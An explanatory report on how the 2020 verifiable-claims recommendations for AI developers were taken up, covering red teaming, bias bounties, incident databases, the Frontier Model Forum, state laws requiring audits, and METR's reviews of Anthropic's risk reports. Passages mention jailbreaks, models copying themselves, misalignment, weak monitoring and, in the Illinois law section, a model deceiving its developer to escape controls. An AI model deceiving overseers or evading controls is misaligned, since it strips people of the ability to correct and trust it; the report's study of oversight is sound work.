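# The Uptake and Assessment of the 2020 Verifiable Claims Recommendations for AI Developers

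## What the 2020 report recommended and how its authors revised it in 2021

In April 2020, 59 researchers published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a long report on how outsiders might check what artificial intelligence (AI) companies say about their own systems. The lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at the AI company OpenAI, and his co-authors came from universities, think tanks, non-profits and other companies. The report made ten recommendations to AI developers, standards bodies, universities and governments. In December 2021, twelve of the 59 published a much shorter article in the journal *Science* that left out three of the ten recommendations and changed the emphasis of several others.

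The 2020 report addressed the gap between AI developers' principles and their conduct. By 2019 more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published statements of AI ethics. The statements were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company's staff followed them. Critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety, and the manufacturer's publicity matters little. AI developers had published principles but so far had little else of this kind.

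Users, regulators and developers all stood to gain from better evidence. A user sending confidential documents to a translation service would like to know whether it keeps its privacy promise. A regulator may need to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's crash. A developer may want proof that its competitors are not cutting corners before it accepts the burden of being careful itself. The authors feared that without that proof, companies would trade safety, privacy and fairness for a competitive edge.

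### What counts as a verifiable claim

Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and argument to judge how likely it is to be true. Such a claim need not be certain, which distinguishes this standard from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, given certain assumptions. In 2020 the authors thought formal methods for machine learning were at an early stage. Real models were too large for the available techniques, and many properties of interest had no mathematical specification to prove.

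Their looser sense of "verify" draws heavily on the assurance case, a document that engineers prepare for nuclear plants and aircraft. The engineer states a top-level claim, such as "this plant is safe", breaks it into narrower subclaims, and supports each one with evidence such as test results, design records or operating history. The engineer also explains explicitly how the evidence supports each subclaim, so a regulator who doubts the conclusion can challenge a specific step in the reasoning.

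How a developer words a claim affects how easily others can check it. The authors' examples include "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an examiner could compare with records of who used which data. They also include a broad promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to see what evidence would refute it.

### The ten recommendations

The authors sorted their proposals by whether they concerned institutions, software or hardware.

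| No. | Area | Mechanism | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutions | Third-party auditing: an independent body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims or practices | A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to research ways of conducting and funding audits |
| 2 | Institutions | Red teaming: a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by thinking and acting as an attacker would | Organisations developing AI | Run red-team exercises; share best practices and tools |
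| 3 | Institutions | Bias and safety bounties: payments to outsiders who find and report unfair or unsafe behaviour in an AI system | AI developers | Pilot such bounties |
| 4 | Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents: cases of undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm | AI developers | Share more information about incidents, including through collaborative channels |
| 5 | Software | Audit trails: traceable records of the steps in a system's design, training, testing and operation | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses |
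| 6 | Software | Interpretability: research into how and why a model produces its outputs | Organisations developing AI, and funders | Support the research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing |
| 7 | Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning: techniques that protect the data and models involved in AI development | AI developers | Develop, share and use suites of tools, with measures of performance against common standards |
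| 8 | Hardware | Secure hardware, including secure enclaves: isolated parts of a chip whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or establish best practices for secure hardware |
| 9 | Hardware | High-precision compute measurement: a detailed account of the computing power a project uses | One or more AI labs | Account for a single project in great detail; report on whether others could adopt the method |
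| 10 | Hardware | Computing power for academic researchers | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding, so that academics can check industry's claims |

Several of the recommendations were small requests. Recommendation 1 was only for a task force to study auditing, because auditors had no established techniques for AI systems and nobody had settled who would pay or how to protect trade secrets. The authors could imagine arrangements ranging from a body with government-backed power to impose sanctions to internal audits with partly published results. Recommendation 3 was for a pilot. Recommendation 9 needed only one laboratory to report on one project, and the authors wrote that they did not favour requiring comprehensive accounts from everyone. Recommendations 2 and 10 went further. Under recommendation 2, AI organisations in general would run red teams, and under recommendation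 10, governments would spend substantially more money.

Counting the recommendations met would therefore be misleading. Audits might spread without a task force, or might not follow even if a task force met and reported.

In its summary of the report, OpenAI wrote that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". It did not specify which ones or by when, so the statement was hard to verify under the report's definition of a verifiable claim, which OpenAI staff had helped write.

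### Adopting a practice and checking a claim

For each mechanism, whether developers follow the practice is a separate question from whether the practice lets an outsider confirm or refute a developer's claim.

A company that hires a red team to attack a new chatbot for a month, then announces that the chatbot is safe to release, has adopted red teaming. But if it publishes neither the attacks nor their results, and shows them to no independent examiner, the public has only the company's word that the chatbot is safe. Brundage and colleagues wrote that a red team could make a lab's safety claims more trustworthy at least to the extent that effective methods exist and the lab demonstrably uses them. They also cautioned that a developer that regularly discloses its failures gives evidence that it finds and admits some of them, but would need some further mechanism to show that the list is complete.

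They acknowledged the limits of the approach, and pointed out that their subtitle refers to "supporting" verifiable claims, not ensuring them. Some important claims cannot be verified at all. Narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, but general claims tend to matter more to society. A developer can demonstrate a score on a particular safety metric far more easily than it can demonstrate safety.

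People also may not check a claim even when they can. Consumers who say they care about privacy often choose the convenient product anyway, and the authors thought the burden of checking should not fall on them. Even when someone shows a claim to be false, the people it harms may lack the political power to force a change. The authors therefore held that governments would still have to oversee developers and require evidence for important claims.

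### The revision in *Science*

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, kept seven mechanisms and regrouped them by who does the work. Red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning improve a developer's internal practice. Third-party auditing, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason or a means to examine the developer and pass what they learn to users. This grouping roughly matches the distinction between adopting a practice and having its adoption checked. The article says developers must follow best practices "and be seen to follow them", but a company can use all four internal mechanisms without outsiders seeing.

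Avin and colleagues left out the three hardware mechanisms without giving a reason. Lack of space may be the whole explanation, but the omission removed the request that governments give academics enough computing power to test industry's claims, one of the more direct proposals for outside scrutiny in the original ten.

The authors took a firmer position on auditing in 2021. In 2020 they had discussed auditors' reputations and the possibility of licensing auditors. They now wrote that audits can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

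The authors also moved closer to supporting mandatory reporting of incidents. A company that discloses its own failures bears the embarrassment alone while its competitors learn from them, and it cannot rely on those competitors to be equally open. In 2020 the authors proposed that a neutral third party collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the names. They mentioned mandatory reporting only as something governments might eventually consider. In 2021 they wrote that incident sharing could become a regulatory requirement, and suggested anonymous voluntary disclosure in the meantime.

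Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, moved from an appendix in 2020 to the main argument in 2021. According to the appendix, American courts ask whether a practice harms consumers by reducing competition, and they have consistently rejected safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe, and the Supreme Court replied that Congress had already made the basic choice in favour of competition. Rival AI labs that agree on a common safety practice therefore cannot assume that good intentions will protect them from liability.

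To reduce the risk, Avin and colleagues suggested that an independent third party could carry out the red teaming. They also suggested that governments could mandate standards for audit trails, or that companies could develop them voluntarily in an open process. Third-party auditing also avoids several of the concerns, because an auditor can see restricted information and release it only in anonymous or aggregate form.

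### Early signs of progress

The *Science* paper cited a contest that Twitter had held that summer as an example of a bounty in practice. The contest grew out of a complaint in September 2020, when a doctoral student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's automatic image cropping favoured his own white face over that of a Black colleague. Other users began running their own tests, and Twitter's machine learning ethics team found that the algorithm tended to favour white people over Black people, and women over men. Twitter (2021) then released the model and the cropping code to the public and invited entries from 30 July to 6 August 2021 for what it called a "one-off challenge".

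The prizes were small, totalling $7,000 according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), but entrants found specific biases. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, found that the algorithm favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

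This worked well as a check on a developer, since outsiders had the actual model and found faults beyond those in Twitter's own study. But the circumstances were unusually easy, because Twitter had already made the code public and had partly retired the algorithm about three months earlier. Grading was harder than in computer security, where an intruder either gets in or does not. The rubric gave extra points for harms that affect more people, and Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this would discourage work on harms to small groups such as trans people.

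It is also doubtful how much credit the 2020 report deserves. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team, told Tech Brew that the idea had come to her three years before the contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference. But she had commented on earlier versions of the report, and one of its co-authors, Ariel Herbert-Voss, was a judge in the contest. Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, but VentureBeat reported that Twitter laid off her entire team in November 2022.

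The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also has mixed origins. TechTalks' *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning* (2021) traces it to 2018, when members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, wanted to classify AI failures and found that nobody had collected any. The engineer Sean McGregor set out to build an AI equivalent of the databases that record aviation accidents. Brundage and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that work on the project had begun. McGregor's acknowledgements list one of them, Jingying Yang, as a sponsor.

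*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described a collection of more than 1,000 reports, in which all reports on the same event share an incident number. Incident 3, for example, consists of eighteen reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. A product manager planning a video service for children could search the collection and learn that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate content.

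Avin and colleagues wrote that the database compiles information from public sources and from developers' own reports, but the McGregor paper they cited describes only publicly available documents from the popular, trade and academic press, along with a form for submitting links to more of them. The difference matters because recommendation 4 called for developers to share what they know. The database has since grown, and *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports downloading 874 incidents from it in January 2025. Its sources have changed less. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database's reports as coming primarily from news and trade media. An outsider can use such a database to contradict a company's claim about its record, provided that a journalist or someone else has already made the failure public.

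Finally, Avin and colleagues cited the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation as an example of the targeted regulation that their mechanisms make possible. The proposal included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, but in December 2021 it had not become law and placed no legal duty on any developer.

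## The case that the recommendations were taken up

In December 2021, when the *Science* article appeared, red teaming, bounties, incident sharing and outside audits were largely optional for AI developers in the United States. By the summer of 2026, seven companies had promised the White House that they would run red teams, share safety information and reward outsiders for reporting faults. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, and the Illinois law also requires a yearly independent audit. All four institutional recommendations of 2020 have some counterpart in these promises and laws, though some match much more closely than others.

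### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments, three of which overlap with the institutional recommendations.

| 2020 recommendation | 2023 commitment | Main difference |
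|---|---|---|
| Run red-team exercises; share best practices and tools | Internal and external red teaming for all major public releases within scope (no. 1); a forum for shared standards and best practices (no. 2) | The commitment is more specific and brings in outside experts |
| Pilot bias and safety bounties | Bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour, or adding AI systems to existing bug bounties (no. 4) | The bounty commitment does not mention bias |
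| Share more information about AI incidents | Work toward sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards (no. 2) | Companies share with each other and with governments; the 2020 authors wanted a broad audience |
| Create a task force on third-party auditing | None | Nobody promised audits |

The companies promised more on red teaming than Brundage and colleagues had recommended. They agreed to look for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's capacity to copy itself, and to publish the results of adversarial testing with each significant new model, which would give outsiders something to examine. But Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect decisions to release a model. It was also unclear whether outside experts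 would test the final version or an earlier one that might still change.

The White House commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that refer to particular models cover only generative systems more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4 and Claude 2, two of the leading models at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

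The closest thing to an audit in the text is a general statement that companies have a duty to have their systems tested externally. External testers examine a model, but the kind of auditor that *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described would also examine the company and could report whether it had kept its other promises.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies' second commitment was to "establish or join a forum" for safety standards and information. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's *Publications* page. Inflection is not among its six members.

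The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the AI industry supports and governs. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety and a clear intention to contribute. The board consists of one executive from each member company. Operating revenue was $3 million in 2025, which is small compared with its members' budgets.

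Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work resembles the second half of recommendation 2, the sharing of best practices and tools. Its first issue brief, *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), proposed a common definition because developers were using the term for many different activities. Later publications cover safety evaluations, security and the design of companies' safety frameworks. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founders set up with philanthropic donors. One grantee, SecureBio, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academic researchers can use the test, as can companies' safety teams, so in this case the Forum has helped outsiders check models for themselves.

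The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing scheme is more closed. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). The Forum built the scheme to comply with antitrust law, which Brundage and colleagues had worried in 2020 and 2021 would be an obstacle.

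*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed a database of anonymised reports from a neutral third party, so that others could learn from them. The Forum has built the confidential exchange, but among six companies and through a body that those companies run. It plans to include other developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. For now, the public cannot see what the members exchanged or whether any of them withheld information. The Forum reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it has not published the evidence an outsider would need to judge that claim.

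The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from compulsory reporting to a government. The Forum argues that companies would share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggered a duty to report, so it would keep most near misses and early warnings in the voluntary channel. This worry about incentives is sensible, but the position also suits the companies, since it keeps many of the events that could embarrass them from regulators.

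The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for an external assessor: confirming a company's own evaluation, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. Confirmation comes close to checking a claim in the 2020 paper's sense. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an assessor could rerun the developer's tests. An assessor could also examine whether a set of hacking puzzles measures the ability to attack real systems. The Forum says, however, that such assessments complement internal work rather than replace it, and it explicitly excludes broader auditing practices from the report. Developers decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the work should go.

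### Incident reporting and safety frameworks become law

California's SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that aligned it with the Californian law. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

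The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, they must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code adds evaluation by independent external experts, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

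Compulsory reporting goes further than recommendation 4, which only called for developers to share more about incidents, and it is close to what Avin and colleagues suggested in 2021. But the American laws cover far fewer events than the 2020 definition of an incident, which included behaviour that could cause harm but had not yet done so. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A case like Twitter's biased image cropping would not qualify. Illinois closely followed the definitions in the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety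 Law* (2026).

Illinois developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. From 2029 the state's emergency management agency will publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. This arrangement is much like the one Brundage and colleagues proposed, but with a public agency in place of their neutral third party.

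### Independent audits in Illinois

The larger change in Illinois concerns auditing, the recommendation that the White House commitments left out. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

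The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, and provide the state with summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. On a literal reading, the auditor must therefore consider whether some of the developer's public safety claims are true, which was the purpose of the 2020 recommendations.

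The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes any material departures from the law, assesses the developer's internal controls, explains the audit method and discloses conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Outside readers will therefore see an independent auditor's findings, but perhaps not the evidence behind them.

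A developer that skips the audit, doesn't follow its own framework, makes a forbidden false statement or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is a far smaller share for the largest developers, so the published finding may matter more to them than the fine.

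### Objections to compulsory audits

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They argued that the audit requirement was premature because AI safety has no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The text of the Act lends some support to this argument. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these hardly exist for frontier AI. Auditors must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the Act does not set up a licence or name a body to approve them. A year earlier, the Forum, whose members will have to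 hire these auditors, had written that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

The NYU Stern Center, which supports the law, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will itself create demand for expertise. It adds that the audit is modest, since the auditor compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. This is a good answer to the complaint about missing safety standards, but it also means that a developer with a weak framework could pass. The Center gives "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a commitment that nobody can audit. A company that writes its framework in such terms makes a claim that no evidence could refute, which is the wording problem that Brundage and colleagues identified in 2020.

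Another difficulty is that developers will choose and pay the private firms that judge their compliance with a public law. Illinois forbids either party to hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The attorney general, not the auditor, decides whether to seek a penalty. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

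*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also considered a more ambitious arrangement, a "regulatory market", in which government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. It treated private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage cites as a precedent the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the accountants who audit companies. He suggests a similar board for AI that could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, but Illinois has not created one.

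Support for audits can be fragile. According to the NYU Stern Center, New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had also failed to secure an audit requirement in California.

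### Whether the 2020 report caused the change

These promises and laws show that the practices spread. Crediting the 2020 report for this would also call for documents that cite it, people who brought its ideas into positions of influence, or at least similarities too specific to be coincidence.

There is little written evidence that these policies drew on the 2020 report. The White House text names the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework but does not mention the report. SB 315, the Illinois law, does not mention it either, though legislators seldom cite research in a statute. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as based in significant part on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are closer models than the 2020 report.

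The clearest link to the 2020 report is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Brundage co-founded in 2025 to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It launched publicly in January 2026 with *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a long paper on how such audits should work. Brundage wrote that "some clues" to his vision for the institute lie in an "earlier megapaper" that proposed third-party auditing as a way to make AI development more trustworthy, a description that fits the 2020 report. Gillian Hadfield, one of the report's co-authors, advises AVERI, and Sean McGregor, who built the AI Incident Database, works there. AVERI is researching audit methods and planning pilots with companies, so it has taken up much of the work that recommendation 1 assigned to a task force. This is direct evidence that the report influenced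 one institution, but not that it influenced the legislators in Illinois.

Other co-authors moved into jobs where they could act on the recommendations. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, founded METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Jade Leung, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Logan Graham, then at the University of Oxford, went on to lead Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic. Fifteen of the 59 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI or Google, both of which signed the White House commitments in 2023.

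These careers are limited evidence that the recommendations were taken up. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* states that most of its listed authors contributed to one or more sections and did not necessarily endorse the whole report. People who already cared about testing AI systems were likely to join such a project and to take jobs in testing afterwards, so their later work may owe more to that prior interest than to the 2020 report.

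Resemblance is weaker evidence still, because *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* borrowed most of its institutional mechanisms from other fields. It took red teaming and bounties from computer security, cited finance and air travel as models for auditing, and recommended learning about incident sharing from the nuclear and cybersecurity industries. Anyone drafting a policy in 2023 could have drawn on the same fields. The Forum's 2023 brief begins its account of red teaming with cybersecurity, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* traces the term further back, to American military war games. The Forum looks to aviation and nuclear energy in its 2026 brief on incidents. The White House text allows a company to meet the bounty commitment by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, and the Illinois phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is a common term in financial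 accounting.

Direct borrowing from these older fields explains the uptake of red teaming, bounties and incident reporting about as well as the 2020 report does. Brundage and colleagues may have helped by gathering the ideas in one place and adapting them to AI, but the promises and laws would probably look much the same without their report. The case for its influence is stronger on auditing, where a lead author has spent the years since trying to build what he recommended.

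## The case that developers' claims still cannot be checked

By July 2024 sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments, but nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out using only what the companies had published about themselves. They found plenty of evidence that companies had adopted the practices, but most of it consisted of the companies' own claims, without independent confirmation.

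### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on red teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company runs red teams internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the exercises cover all the dangers the commitment lists. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

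OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Inflection, the only first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teams had covered every danger on the list. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The average for bounties and other ways for outsiders to report faults was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models.

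A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of action. The researchers gave a point only when a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. This explanation does not apply to bounties, which attract no reports if nobody knows about them.

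High scores need just as much caution. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there. Every company earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum by belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute, but the researchers could not tell whether members used it to share information about risks. Fourteen companies had perfect scores for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark. OpenAI's 83% therefore means that it had published suitable documents for 25 of the 30 indicators, but nobody outside the company had confirmed that it followed all 25 practices.

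The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report on their actions six months after signing. Either step would have made the researchers' work easier, but they still could not have checked whether a company's documents were accurate.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's job is to see what lies behind a developer's documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and his co-authors defined a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the developer's systems and practices with relevant standards. They presented this as a long-term vision in January 2026, nearly six years after the 2020 report called for a task force on auditing.

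Most outside assessments at the time relied on public information and publicly available products, so the assessors saw little more than an ordinary customer could. They could not find out the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers gave assessors more access, but under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public. These developers could also influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors published.

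Brundage and his co-authors proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit gives. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best existing practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the organisation more broadly. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

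At the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out material deception by the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes both levels as not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally, and calls for research and pilots to make them feasible.

Deception is hard to rule out. Suppose a company tells its auditor that it has five advanced models. The auditor can test all five, but to rule out a sixth, the auditor would need to account for the company's computing power and be sure that nobody had altered the records. The tools for doing this are still immature, so even an honest company cannot yet prove that it has no sixth model.

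Audits also go out of date. A developer may change a model or the software around it within days of an audit, so the paper calls for auditors to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and for automated monitoring between the deeper examinations.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is probably the most thorough public test of a developer's claims so far. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The section is structured much like an assurance case, with eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each.

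In its previous report, in February, Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and had cited a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", and judged that the survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim, but agreed with the claim because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

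In the autumn METR published three more pieces of work on Anthropic, under three different sets of terms.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The research abilities of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
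| 20 October | The August report's section on misalignment | The internal version of the report, and nothing else | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| 5 November | The August report's section on automated research, and the speed of Anthropic's progress | The private version of the report, about 11 weeks of access to internal data, and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether its findings depended on it |

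The summary METR (2026) wrote in September first appeared in Anthropic's document on the model. METR did disclose Anthropic's editing rights in a note when it republished the text.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

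The November work was about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company had told the public that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to a news report carried by Webull, it also said that its models did not meet its threshold for additional safeguards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

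In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

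METR separately estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of its team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

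### Whether the checking worked

Anthropic made a public statement about its own research. METR, an outside body, saw the private figures behind it and said publicly that the statement gave too weak an impression. The claim was therefore arguably verifiable in the 2020 sense, at least for METR. METR published its criticism in the same month that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, when the company had good reason to want a quiet review. METR has also worked with Google, Meta and OpenAI, which joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

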